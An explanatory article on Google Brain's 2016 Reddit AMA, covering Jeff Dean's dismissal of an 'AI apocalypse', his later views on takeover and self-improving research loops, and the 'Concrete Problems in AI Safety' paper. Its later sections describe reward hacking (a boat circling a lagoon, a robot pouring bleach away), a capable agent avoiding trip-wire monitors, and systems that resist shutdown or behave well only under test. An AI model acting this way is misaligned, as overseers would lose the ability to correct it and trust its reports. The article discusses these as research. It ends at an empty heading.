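# The Google Brain team's r/MachineLearning AMA, August 2016

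## What was the AMA, and what did it show about how Google Brain worked?

On 11 August 2016, members of Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, answered questions on r/MachineLearning, a Reddit forum for machine learning researchers, students and hobbyists. The session was an AMA ("ask me anything"), in which guests open a discussion thread and type replies to questions that anyone with an account can post, while readers vote on the questions and answers. Geoffrey Hinton, the team's best-known scientist, had already done an AMA alone in November 2014, which KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) covered.

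Today, people usually bring up the 2016 session because of one remark that Jeff Dean, the team's head, made about an AI apocalypse. Reporters at the time paid more attention to the team itself, especially the unusual ways some of its members had come to join it.

### Google Brain in 2016

Machine learning means getting a computer to do a task by fitting it to examples, whereas older programs followed written rules. Lewis-Kraus (2016), in *The Great A.I. Awakening*, a New York Times Magazine article on the team, explained the difference with cats. A programmer working the older way tells the computer that a cat has four legs, whiskers and pointed ears, and the program then fails on a Scottish Fold, whose ears droop. With machine learning, the programmer supplies many labelled photographs and a neural network, which is a web of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections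 until the network's outputs match the labels. Deep learning uses networks with many layers, so that one layer finds edges, a later layer finds circles among the edges, and an even later layer finds faces among the circles.

This idea was unfashionable for most of the field's history. Google Brain began in 2011, when Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor consulting for Google, ran into Dean in an office kitchen and described a small neural network project. Dean joined part-time and suggested bringing in Greg Corrado, a colleague with a background in neuroscience. The group became known for a network trained on millions of unlabelled stills from YouTube, which formed a stable pattern for a cat's face. The group still had fewer than ten people when it moved out of X, Google's experimental lab. Lewis-Kraus estimated that it had about a hundred by 2016.

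By then the team had contributed to widely used products such as Google Photos, speech recognition, search, and SmartReply, which drafts short answers to emails. In November 2015 Google had also released TensorFlow, the team's software for building and training neural networks, for anyone to use for free. Much of the r/MachineLearning audience would have known Brain mainly as the team behind TensorFlow.

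People often confuse AI safety with long-term risk, but a researcher can take AI safety seriously and still think little of long-term risk. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing unintended harm, which can be as small as a cleaning robot breaking a vase. Long-term risk is the possibility that future AI, far more capable than that of 2016, causes a catastrophe such as humans losing control or going extinct.

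### The session and the record of it

The thread was open for about a week before the team answered questions. *Timeline of Google Brain* dates the AMA to 4 August, which seems to be the day the thread went up, while Clark told readers of the newsletter Import AI, in *Issue 2*, that the team would take questions on the 11th. On the 10th, Search Engine Roundtable's *The Google Brain Team To Answer Questions On Machine Learning Tomorrow* (2016) was still inviting people to submit questions. It also quoted the team's introduction, which described its mission as making intelligent machines and using them "to improve people's lives".

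Eight participants are known by name, and there were probably more. The eight were Dean, Hinton, Corrado, Martin Wattenberg, Doug Eck, TensorFlow product manager Zak Stone, and Chris Olah and Dan Mané, who had co-written the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" seven weeks earlier. This account of their answers relies on journalists and bloggers who read the thread, most of them within about a week, so it can't describe answers that none of them reported.

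The AMA was popular on the forum. KDnuggets, a data science site, ranked it first among the forum's posts of 2016, in a list that TechFeed reposted as *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, 2016*. The AMA's vote total is missing, but 602 is a rough minimum. A comic strip about linear regression led September with that many votes, according to KDnuggets' *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, September*, and it ranked below the AMA for the year.

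### The highest-voted answer

*Quick facts on the Google Brain AMA*, a blogger's review of the thread two days after the session, found that Dean was the most responsive of the Googlers. The answer with the most votes was about the origin of dropout. The blogger reprinted it without a name, but its mentions of graduate students and a Toronto lecture point to Hinton.

Dropout reduces overfitting, which happens when a network fits the quirks of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. For each training example, the method switches off a random subset of the units. This keeps a unit from depending on any particular other unit, since that one may be switched off for the next example.

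Hinton described three moments of insight. In about 2004 Radford Neal, a statistician, suggested that the brain might be so large because it was learning many models at once. Pooling the predictions of many models usually beats relying on one. Hinton first thought that learning many models would waste hardware, since each would have to learn the same features separately. Then it occurred to him that the "models" could be the different subsets of units active at any moment, all sharing one set of connections. This is attractive because a network of n units has 2ⁿ possible subsets, so even a hundred units contain about 10³⁰ overlapping models while using the hardware of one.

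The second moment came at a bank where the tellers kept changing. Hinton decided that the bank must be moving them around to prevent fraud, which would require employees to cooperate. He reasoned that randomly removing neurons should prevent "conspiracies" among them in the same way.

Hinton first tried the idea "rather sloppily", found it no better than the standard remedy of keeping the squared connection strengths small, and forgot about it for seven years. In 2011 the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou gave a talk in Toronto. As Hinton heard it, Papadimitriou said the whole point of sexual reproduction was to break up complex co-adaptations, meaning sets of genes that work only together, though Hinton added that he "may not have said it quite like that". Hinton recognised the idea and went back to it with graduate students, and this time it worked very well.

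This probably did well because many of the forum's readers trained networks and used the tool it explains, and because it shows that a good idea can fail on a careless first test. The education needed for a career in machine learning made the headlines, but readers hardly ever voted for questions about it. By the same blogger's count, about 40 questions, or 5% of the total, were on that subject, which implies a thread of roughly 800 questions. Those 40 got about one vote each.

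### Did degrees matter?

Business Insider's *You don't need to have a computer science degree from Stanford* (2016) collected the more surprising careers from the thread. Olah had done one year of university mathematics in Texas, then dropped out to help a friend dispute an arrest. He won a Thiel Fellowship (a grant for young people who skip or leave university) to work on 3D printers, then joined Brain as an intern. Mané had majored in philosophy. Wattenberg, a mathematician by background, had spent six years in journalism. Eck had studied English literature and creative writing while teaching himself to program, and Hinton had earned a degree in experimental psychology and then worked for a year as a carpenter. Tom's Hardware's *Google Brain AMA* added graphic design, art history and economics to the list.

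Corrado wrote that "degrees matter less than you might think" because machine learning was so new. To get started, Corrado said, a person needed college-level vector calculus and linear algebra, and fluency in a programming language such as Python or C++.

By contrast, the blogger counted 78% of the team as having doctorates, 34% master's degrees and 95% bachelor's degrees. The blogger used software to collect the comments and count the words in them, but gathered the education data by hand and gave neither the sources nor the number of people. With ordinary rounding, the smallest group that could produce all three percentages has 41 members, 32 of them with doctorates. Only eight participants are known, so the count may have covered everyone on the list of possible answerers that Google posted with the thread, whether or not they wrote anything. If 41 is the right number, the count still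 covered less than half of a team of a hundred. The exact percentage therefore deserves little weight, but the finding that most of those counted had doctorates is more reliable, since the blogger would have to have wrongly credited at least a dozen people with doctorates for it to be false.

Most of Brain had a PhD, but that doesn't contradict Corrado, who was writing about what it takes to get started, which is much less than it takes to get hired at Brain. People with unusual beginnings can also go on to earn doctorates, as Eck and Hinton did among the five people in Business Insider's list. The count also doesn't show which subjects the PhDs were in. In Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), a former Brain researcher recalled that the great majority of early machine learning researchers had trained in some other field and then taught themselves, because the field had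 grown faster than doctoral programmes could train people. On this account, a degree *in machine learning* mattered little in 2016, but long research training of some kind was close to the norm, and Olah, who had no degree, was a real exception. By 2023, according to the same essay, this had changed, and most new hires came straight from doctorates in machine learning.

### The Brain Residency

The team had one formal route for outsiders, the Brain Residency, a one-year training programme in deep learning research. Google announced it in October 2015, and the first group started in June 2016, two months before the AMA. Stone wrote in the thread that the team actively encouraged people with non-traditional backgrounds to apply. Dean praised the mix of physicists, mathematicians, biologists, neuroscientists and engineers among the residents, and tied it to a worry about the lack of diversity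 in AI research and in computer science generally. *Why AI Needs Diversity* (2016), the Australian Computer Society's article on the session, took its theme from that worry. In Dean's experience, people with different expertise working together achieve "things that none of you could do individually".

Later accounts from Google support the claim that the residents' backgrounds varied, and they also show how selective the program was. *Google Brain Residency Program* (Dean and Phillips, 2017) reports that residents' degrees ranged from a BA to a PhD and that some had spent years in industry. *The Google Brain Team* (Dean, 2017), a review of the team's year, reports that the first class had 27 residents from more than 2,200 applicants, or about one in eighty. The team also hosted 46 student interns that year, most of them doctoral students, so the ordinary academic route was still bringing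 in more young researchers than the Residency.

The residency seems to have worked as training. Seven months in, residents had submitted 21 papers but received only eight acceptances, five of them at BayLearn, a regional meeting. Most of the other papers were awaiting a decision from ICLR, one of the field's main conferences. By July 2017, Metz and Liu (2017) reported in *The Google Brain Residency Program* that residents had more than 30 papers at leading venues, including 15 at ICLR. Some of this work was substantial. For example, Barret Zoph, a resident, and Quoc Le, who had been Brain's first intern, trained one neural network to design others. But the residents had been very strictly selected, and they worked with experienced mentors and used Google's computers, so their record is poor evidence of what a self-taught person could expect elsewhere.

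After their year at Brain, many of the class stayed as employees. Others went straight on to doctorates at places such as Stanford, Berkeley and Oxford, even though degrees supposedly mattered little at the lab. One of them, Melody Guan, had arrived with a background in statistics, physics and chemistry and no serious programming experience, and left for Stanford's computer science programme.

### How the team chose its projects

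Asked about research priorities, Dean said the team looked for areas with significant open problems whose solution would allow "significantly more intelligent agents and systems". Much of the work fell under themes that he called "moonshots". His example, which ACS quoted at length, was to develop algorithms that could truly understand and summarise long texts, or collections of hundreds of documents, and answer questions about them. Nobody had a particular product in mind for this. The team worked on other projects with Google's product teams, and pursued some simply out of curiosity. Residents and interns also influenced the group to work on topics that researchers in the field were excited about at the time.

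Dean's review of 2016 fits his description fairly well, though it is weak evidence because he wrote both and meant the review to show the team at its best. The curiosity-driven work included 27 papers at the three leading machine learning conferences, robot arms that tried to grasp objects about 800,000 times, and Magenta, a project on generating music and art. On the product side, the team had helped to replace the whole of Google Translate with a neural network, which for some language pairs closed up to 85% of the gap between the old system and human translation. The moonshot is harder to find, since the review's section on language is mainly about translation and has nothing on answering questions about long documents.

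Lewis-Kraus, who began spending time in Brain's offices that June, provides a more independent view. To him, Brain felt more like a club than a corporate department. His article's account of Translate shows how one product collaboration began. In February 2016, Corrado and Dean joined Macduff Hughes, the director of Translate, at lunch during a company retreat and proposed rebuilding the service. Hughes guessed that it would take three years. Dean thought they could do it by the end of the year, and they did. The researchers came up with the idea themselves, without being assigned it by management.

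The former researcher, who had just been laid off and had no reason to flatter Google, agrees about the freedom in the 2023 essay, calling the culture "freewheeling" and "bottom-up". The researcher also gives three reasons why a company would pay for this, which reporters did not record in the AMA answers. Famous researchers attract other good hires. Open-ended work had produced things that later earned or saved a lot of money, including TensorFlow and the new Translate. Published research could also draw a whole field towards problems that Google was well placed to exploit. Dean would not say in 2016 how much Google was paying. The whole answer that ACS printed was "We don't reveal specifics about our budget."

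### DeepMind, medicine and the appetite for data

Many people in the thread asked why Google had two machine learning groups. Google had bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014, and it kept a separate identity until the two groups merged in 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the replies, the groups worked together where they could, although an ocean separated them. A Brain intern had helped shape a core component of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. This component let AlphaGo learn by playing against itself. The two groups also met regularly about health care. Brain presumably also helped DeepMind move from Torch, an older software framework, to TensorFlow. The article says the Brain team needed help when Google made this move, but that looks garbled, because Brain had built TensorFlow and Dean's review lists DeepMind among the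 organisations that adopted it.

Corrado called better and more available medical care "the single greatest opportunity for applied machine learning today". The team's evidence was a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of preventable blindness, from photographs of the retina. Before the end of the year, the team published a paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* showing that the system performed on a par with board-certified ophthalmologists. Turning such results into a business was harder. In the former researcher's judgement, established companies learned machine learning more easily than Google learned a new industry, and Google's health division was the most prominent example.

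Corrado also acknowledged that algorithms needed vastly more examples than a person does to learn the same task, calling them "wildly 'inefficient' data consumers". Recognising handwritten digits takes far less data than telling dog breeds apart in photographs, which takes less than learning to summarise a film's plot by watching it. He considered learning more from less data a very exciting research problem, but did not think the shortage should stop anybody, because people could already find enough data for many tasks.

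Medical records are an obvious case where the data exist but are sensitive, and one team member mentioned plans to combine deep learning with differential privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the result of a computation will hardly depend on any one person's record, usually achieved by adding measured amounts of random noise. Five months later, Dean's review reported progress on this work and placed it under AI safety, in the same paragraph as "Concrete Problems".

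## What did Jeff Dean say about an AI apocalypse, and what did he mean?

Dean made his remark about an AI apocalypse in reply to a questioner who cited Fei-Fei Li, then director of Stanford's AI lab, and linked fear of AI to the field's lack of diversity and of "humanistic thinking". The idea probably came from *When Humanity Meets A.I.* (Chokshi, Chen and Li, 2016), a podcast that appeared about six weeks before the AMA.

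On the podcast, Li said that people around her kept talking about two crises as if they were unrelated. One was that "terminators are coming next door", meaning that AI would turn evil and rule over people. The other was the lack of diversity in computing, which she called total in AI. Li hypothesized that both came from a lack of humanistic thinking in how the field taught and developed its technology.

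On evil machines, Li argued that technologies are neutral. A knife does good or harm depending on who holds it, so society needs technologists who think about people. On diversity, she argued that the field celebrated geekiness and so put off talented students who cared about problems such as cancer or an ageing society. She had some evidence about recruitment from a two-week summer camp that she and a former student ran for girls in the early years of high school. Every technical project at the camp had a humane purpose, such as using depth sensors to monitor hand hygiene in hospitals. A survey before and after the camp found a statistically significant change in the girls' thinking. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the humane message from that of everything else at the camp, and it has no bearing on whether a more humanistic field would build safer AI.

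### Two versions of the answer

The better-known version of Dean's answer comes from the technology news site Recode, which published its story on 13 August, two days after the AMA. Bhuiyan (2016), in *The Head of Google's Brain Team Is More Worried About Lack of Diversity…*, quoted Dean as "personally not worried about an AI apocalypse", which he considered "a completely made-up fear". The quotation resumed with "I am concerned about the lack of diversity in the AI research community", a concern he extended to computer science in general. Bhuiyan noted that Dean had emphasised part of the quotation. A blog's copy of the article has lost the italics, but he most likely stressed "am", which would make the second sentence a deliberate contrast with the first.

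The ACS article followed on 19 August. It also reported that Dean was not worried about an apocalypse, but said he had concerns about "AI safety and policy" as well as diversity. The first article did not mention safety, and it alone included the harshest phrase, "completely made-up fear".

Dean may have edited his answer in the six days between the two articles, since Reddit lets people change their comments. Or Recode may have shortened it. Bhuiyan interrupted the quotation after "made-up fear" to name the speaker, and could have left out words there without marking the omission. ACS quoted only fragments, so its writer could also have joined phrases from separate replies.

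Recode's version is good evidence that Dean strongly dismissed the apocalypse, but it doesn't mention AI safety, so it is poor evidence that he dismissed that too. ACS's version is direct evidence that he took safety seriously. It also fits his team's part in "Concrete Problems", which Dean mentioned under AI safety in his own review of the year.

Bhuiyan's headline ranked diversity above "Robot Takeover" among Dean's worries. This was technically accurate, since Dean was concerned about the first and not the second. But the ranking suggests that Dean had weighed the two dangers against each other, when the questioner had asked about both and he had answered each part. Bhuiyan went further in the story, telling readers that robot takeover was "not an issue at all" according to an expert in a position to know. The blogger who copied the article was less impressed, and remarked that a man who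 designs these systems would naturally worry more about inputs than outcomes.

Other outlets gave the remark less attention. ACS put diversity in its headline and left out the apocalypse, while Tom's Hardware led with DeepMind, health care and privacy.

### What Dean's answer commits him to

Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- A film-like revolt, in which machines turn on people out of malice, is fiction.
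- Long-term risk is negligible.
- Present work on AI safety is worthwhile.

Dean clearly said the film plot is fiction. Whether he also dismissed long-term risk depends on what he meant by "apocalypse". If he had Li's terminators in mind, he may have been dismissing only the film plot. But the word normally covers any catastrophe of that size, whatever its cause, and he made no exception, so readers could fairly take him to mean long-term risk as well. "Completely made-up" is also stronger than "not worried". It means the fear has no basis, while people can be unworried about a real danger because it is remote or because worrying wouldn't help.

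Recode's version leaves open whether safety work is worthwhile, while ACS's version strongly suggests that Dean thought it was. A person can consistently call a robot revolt fiction and support safety research, because AI can do harm without revolting. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase by accident.

Long-term risk isn't necessarily negligible just because the revolt is fiction. The more serious worry doesn't require malice either. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised it with Dean in a February 2025 interview with him and his Google colleague Noam Shazeer, describing the danger of a very capable system that is "optimizing for some other objective" than the one its makers intended (Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*). Li's link between her two crises doesn't account for this danger. Humane technologists are the remedy if technology is neutral and only its users are good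 or bad, but they can also cause accidents by building a system that pursues the wrong thing.

### The case for Dean, and the reply

The best argument for Dean's position starts with the limits of AI in 2016. In an interview with Martin Ford for *Architects of Intelligence* (Packt, 2018), Dean said that researchers usually picked one problem and trained a model that became very good at it but "can't do anything else". A system that reads photographs of retinas has no way to take over the world. Dean said a generally intelligent system would need a single model that could do hundreds of thousands of things and draw on them to learn the next one, and nobody had one.

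AI was already failing in ways that hurt people. In 2015 Google Photos labelled Black people as "gorillas". *Diversity Crisis in AI, 2017 edition* (2017), an article on fast.ai, gives this and other examples from Google. Talk of terminators could draw limited public attention away from faults that engineers knew about and could fix. Engineers have also made dangerous technology safe before. In the 2025 interview, Dean gave the example of aeroplane software, which has a good record at "a pretty risky task".

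All this supports the view that catastrophe was not close in 2016, but it doesn't show that the fear was made-up, because the fear was about systems that didn't exist yet. Patel replied to the aeroplane comparison that nobody can put a 737 in a box with a lot of computing power and get version 1,000 back a couple of years later. Something like this might happen with AI that does AI research, as each version helps to build the next. If a company trains an ordinary model badly and it spreads misinformation, the company can correct the training. But a flaw in a model at the start of such a loop could carry over into its successors, and people might not discover it until they faced millions of copies of an AI that programs as well as Dean.

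Shazeer thought that models could check one another's output, since analysing text seems easier than generating it. Patel answered that AI would eventually write much of the code for the checkers too. Dean would need to rule the loop out to call the fear *completely* made-up, but neither he nor Shazeer tried to, and Shazeer said he expected a lot of acceleration. This exchange doesn't prove that the loop will happen or that it would go wrong.

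### Would a more varied field build better AI?

The other half of Dean's answer was better received, but it also needs an argument. As evidence, he cited the Brain Residency in the thread, whose residents included physicists, biologists and neuroscientists. That is diversity of expertise, whereas Li was talking mainly about women and underrepresented minorities. Dean did mention "other kinds of diversity" among the residents, but neither article reports him saying which kinds.

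One argument is that varied groups think better. *AI Is in Danger of Becoming Too Male* (Mateos-Garcia and John, 2019) cited research on collective decision-making and creativity in which cognitively diverse groups tended to make better decisions, and it proposed more diverse teams as a way to reduce AI's risks. But cognitive diversity means differences in how people think, and gender or ethnicity is only a rough guide to that. The argument fits Dean's physicists and biologists better than it fits the concern about who is missing from the field.

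A more direct argument is that people notice failures that affect people like themselves. The AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, reasoned this way in a study that Fortune (2019) summarised. In a typical case, Google Translate turned a pair of Turkish sentences about a doctor and a nurse into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse", although Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she". A team with more women might well have caught this earlier, but the example proves only that the existing team let it through.

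A team that notices a fault also has to fix it. When Saunders (2019), in *First Person*, asked Dean about bias, Dean gave the example of a model that learns from photographs of North American weddings and is then shown Indian ones. As technical remedies, he proposed collecting data that match the people who will use the system, or adjusting the model so that comparable groups have an equal chance of a given outcome. A varied team is more likely to notice that the Indian weddings are missing, but it still has to collect the photographs.

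So the argument is fairly strong for failures that harm particular groups, and weaker for accidents in general, which may surprise everyone equally. Dean continued to make it, telling Saunders that the "breadth of people" who use these services should create them, and pointing to Google's new research lab in Accra, Ghana. Neowin reported that he later wrote on Twitter that AI needed to be welcoming to all people and was not. Google was an example, since women made up 10% of its AI research staff, according to AI Now, compared with 15% at Facebook.

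It is possible to worry about both diversity and catastrophe. In June 2016 the Future of Life Institute (2016), a group known for its work on long-term risk, published an article suggesting that the field's lack of diversity might be distorting its whole idea of "intelligence". The writer admitted this might be wrong, but thought nobody could know until more kinds of people took part in the field.

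### Dean's views after 2016

Dean's tone had softened by 2018. When Ford asked about the risks of AI, Dean started with jobs, recalling a 2016 White House group in which about 20 machine learning researchers and 20 economists discussed the effects on work. He was therefore thinking about job losses around the time of the AMA, though neither report of his answer mentions them. He then turned to superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human. He was "not as worried" about that, and associated it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written a book on its dangers. Dean said researchers could shape how society used machine learning, and the results would be "fantastic" if they made good choices. He also saw a role for regulation, provided that experts informed it. Ford let his interviewees revise the text, so Dean probably considered the phrase "not as worried" more carefully than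 anything he wrote in the AMA.

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), which Dean wrote with Cuéllar, Hennessy and others, warned that the AI community might split between those who would leave AI alone and those who would overregulate it. The paper called for people to work alongside AI, partly so that they could act as safeguards if a system went wrong.

Dean himself discussed AI takeover in the interview with Patel. He described his view as "somewhere in the middle" between people who expect AI to overwhelm humanity and people who see nothing to worry about. He wanted to use policy and technical safeguards to steer away from a future in which "the computer will take over", and called this an engineering problem. One safeguard he suggested was to let AI explore ideas for better algorithms while a person decided which ones went into the core system. Dean thought that making such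 systems safe was possible but by no means easy.

This is a change from 2016, at least in what Dean was willing to say. He was still optimistic, but he now spoke of needing policy and engineering to prevent a danger he had earlier dismissed as completely made-up. Part of the difference may be the setting, since a long interview leaves more room for qualifications than a forum reply. The technology had also moved towards the general systems that he had described to Ford as a distant goal. In July 2026 he said that models' ability to complete complex tasks had grown faster than he expected, and that agents could work on some problems for days or even weeks, according to a Chinese-language report by Zhang (张), *Google首席科学家Jeff Dean*.

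Dean left Google the next month to found Discovery Loop with three colleagues. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has since raised $1.2 billion to build AI that runs experiments. Its first project is to improve its own machine learning algorithms through automated experiments, according to *只失业了一秒钟* (Liu 刘, 2026). This is an early form of the loop that Patel had asked about. People and AI will propose the research ideas together at first, but the company's long-term aim is to automate more of the process. As it does, it will be harder to keep the safeguard Dean proposed in 2025, which was to have a person decide which changes go in.

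## What did "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" propose?

When Dean dismissed the AI apocalypse, members of his team had already published an account of what could go wrong with AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five ways a machine learning system could cause an accident, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. It treated deliberate misuse as a separate subject.

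Three of the six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at UC Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, then a new non-profit lab. They thanked Corrado for detailed feedback and Dean for discussions and comments, so both presumably knew the paper's argument well by the AMA. No report of the session records what anyone said about it.

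Amodei is not among the AMA's known participants, probably because he had already left Google. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he recalled joining OpenAI in about July 2016. He had moved by 31 August, when the Future of Life Institute published *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), in which he discussed the paper with Seth Baum, head of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

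### Origins

In March and April 2015, Olah, Steinhardt and Amodei, who was then at Baidu, talked about the state of machine learning with Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt*, most methods focused on accuracy, and researchers did "fairly limited" work on other goals, such as fairness, transparency (letting programmers understand the reasoning behind a prediction) and calibration. A calibrated system is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

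One difficulty is that fairness and calibration, unlike accuracy, can't be judged from a single prediction. The notes also list reducing the possible risks of AI among the goals industry might neglect. All this was the impression of three researchers, who gave no count of papers to support it.

Amodei told Baum that his interest began with speech recognisers, which could nearly match people on clean recordings of American speakers but fail badly on accents or noise. He found research on such failures, but it was scattered and often tied to particular applications. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and found their warnings about AI smarter than humans thought-provoking but remote from anything he could test. He told Wiblin that machine learning researchers largely thought AI safety was about machines that would "malevolently rise up and attack their creators".

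### Avoiding side effects

Most of the paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a system, called an agent, tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. The agent's objective function is the rule that assigns the reward. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office.

Suppose the robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The objective function gives the vase no value, so the robot will knock it over if that is even slightly faster. The designer could penalize breaking vases, but could hardly list everything else in the office that the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested penalizing any change to the environment. They reasoned that people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them, so most accidental changes are for the worse.

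In an example with invented numbers, the robot gets 100 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for each second it takes. Going through the vase takes 20 seconds and going around it takes 30, so the robot scores 10 points more by breaking the vase. The designer then adds a penalty for each unit of change, counting the moved box as 2 units and the broken vase as 5.

| Penalty per unit of change | Through the vase | Around the vase | Doing nothing |
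|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| 1 | 73 | 68 | 0 |
| 3 | 59 | 64 | 0 |
| 40 | −200 | −10 | 0 |

The vase is safe once the penalty exceeds 2. Above 35, the robot would lose more points than it earned by delivering the box, so it does nothing. The range that works depends on the job. Suppose the same robot could also earn 70 points, after a deduction for its time, by tidying the whole room, which involves 50 units of change. It would refuse at any penalty above 1.4, so no single penalty would both protect the vase and let the robot tidy the room.

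The designer also has to decide what counts as change. The simplest measure compares the room with how it started, but this penalizes the robot for changes that other people make. If the penalty is 3 points per unit and a colleague rearranges the furniture (10 units, say), the robot loses 30 points, which it could avoid by keeping the colleague out. A better measure compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The robot is then no longer penalized for the furniture, though standing still can itself do damage if the robot is carrying something heavy.

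### Avoiding reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the objective function in a way its designers did not intend. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes.

This happens because the objective function measures a proxy for what the designer wants. The two may normally be correlated, but the correlation can break down once a system optimizes heavily for the proxy, which economists call Goodhart's law. In the paper's example, the amount of bleach a robot uses is a fair guide to how much it cleans, until the designer rewards it for using bleach and it pours the bleach down the drain.

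Amodei later described a real case to Wiblin. OpenAI had trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon full of targets and circled there without finishing the race.

One remedy in the paper is the trip wire. The designer deliberately leaves a loophole open, monitors it, and stops the agent if it exploits the loophole. This gives a warning but doesn't remove the agent's incentive to cheat. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also notes that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it, and do something harmful but less obvious.

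### Scalable oversight

Sometimes the designer can recognise success, but checking for it often is impractical. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but people wouldn't want a robot that asked everyone in the office about every object. If it asks rarely, it must rely the rest of the time on signals that are easier to get but can be misleading. Amodei gave Baum the example of a concert ticket, which is valuable before the concert and rubbish afterwards.

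The paper's main remedy is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of attempts and has to learn which easily observed signals predict it. As a first experiment, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested showing the reward on a random 10% of attempts and checking whether the agent learned nearly as fast as it would if it saw every reward.

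A year later Christiano, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind tried a related method. They showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour, asked which was better, and trained a model to predict the answers. The agent then learned from the model's predictions. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) explains that such a system can limit its questions to the cases where it is most uncertain.

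### Safe exploration

An agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn, and some of them are dangerous. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket. If it has never encountered a socket, it can't know from experience to avoid one, and some common exploration methods choose actions at random.

Researchers had already studied safe exploration more than any of the other four problems. Engineers can program an agent to avoid the dangers they know about, such as by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This becomes harder when an agent runs something like a power grid, where nobody can list all the possible failures. One remedy is to let the agent experiment only where people can recover from its worst action. For example, a quadcopter can experiment while flying high enough for someone to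 take over before it crashes.

### Robustness to distributional shift

A cleaning robot trained on factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets. Its training data contained no offices or pets, but it may be as confident in the office as in the factory. Amodei partly blamed this problem for Google Photos' offensive labelling of Black people, because the system had trained mostly on photographs of white people.

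One remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new setting. If an input x has probability p₀(x) in training and p\*(x) in use, each example of it gets the weight p\*(x)/p₀(x). So if carpet made up 1% of the robot's training and makes up 10% of the office, each carpet example counts ten times.

Weighting examples works only if the right response to each input is the same in both places, so it fails if a stain needs bleach in the factory but water in the office. It also can't help with pets, since there are no examples of them to weight. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted systems that could also recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help or act cautiously. That requires something like calibration, which three of them had in 2015 called neglected.

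### How the authors treated long-term risk

Amodei and colleagues wrote that public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective function. They thought this could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and that researchers could study accidents productively without discussing such scenarios. Olah (2016) likewise called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the 22 June post on Google's research blog that announced the paper.

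Olah described the five problems as minor at present but important for future systems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concludes that the risk of larger accidents is hard to gauge, and that it is prudent to develop an approach to safety that will still apply as systems become more powerful. Neither text denies the danger, and the paper's conclusion is much milder than Dean's phrase "completely made-up".

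The main argument for tying safety work to present systems is that researchers can find out when they are wrong. Amodei called this the "empirical feedback loop". A researcher suspects a problem, tests for it, finds that the system has only part of it, and tries again. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, he added that most research had gone into making systems better at predicting and acting, and much less into giving them complicated goals. If general AI arrived before researchers had much practice at specifying goals, they might get the goals wrong when it mattered most.

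The framing also made the subject respectable. Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic about long-term risk, told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone, relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. Amodei told Baum that the press, AI researchers and people worried about long-term risk had all reacted well. Etzioni's approval is harder to discount than the other two accounts, because Amodei was hardly a neutral judge and Krakovna had given feedback on the paper.

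### Does it leave out what is distinctive about powerful AI?

A cleaning robot can't talk its owner out of switching it off, and people can fix its mistakes. A highly capable system might stop people from switching it off or correcting it. It might also behave well in tests because it recognises the tests. A remedy that works on every weak system could therefore fail on a strong one, much as the robot's factory training fails in the office.

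Baum didn't press this objection, but Amodei addressed it when Baum asked how people had reacted to the paper. He said Bostrom's scenarios were what the five problems would look like in a system more powerful than humans. He accepted that such scenarios might arise eventually and was glad people were thinking about them. His disagreement with those people was "more tactical": he wanted to work on what he could test, and hoped this would shed light on the rest.

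The causes are plausibly the same. A superhuman system with the wrong objective has the same basic fault as the boat in the lagoon. But the same remedy may not work on both, as the paper's warning about trip wires shows. Amodei conceded part of this to Wiblin in 2017, when he said there were "almost certainly" problems specific to powerful systems. He was less confident that anyone could identify them yet, so he preferred to start with problems that people could already identify.

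Some of Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI still didn't see how this work connected to general AI. He replied that it would give them a head start if it did connect, and would still be useful machine learning research if it didn't. This is a good reason to do the work, but it doesn't show that the work will be enough.

### Reward hacking ten years later

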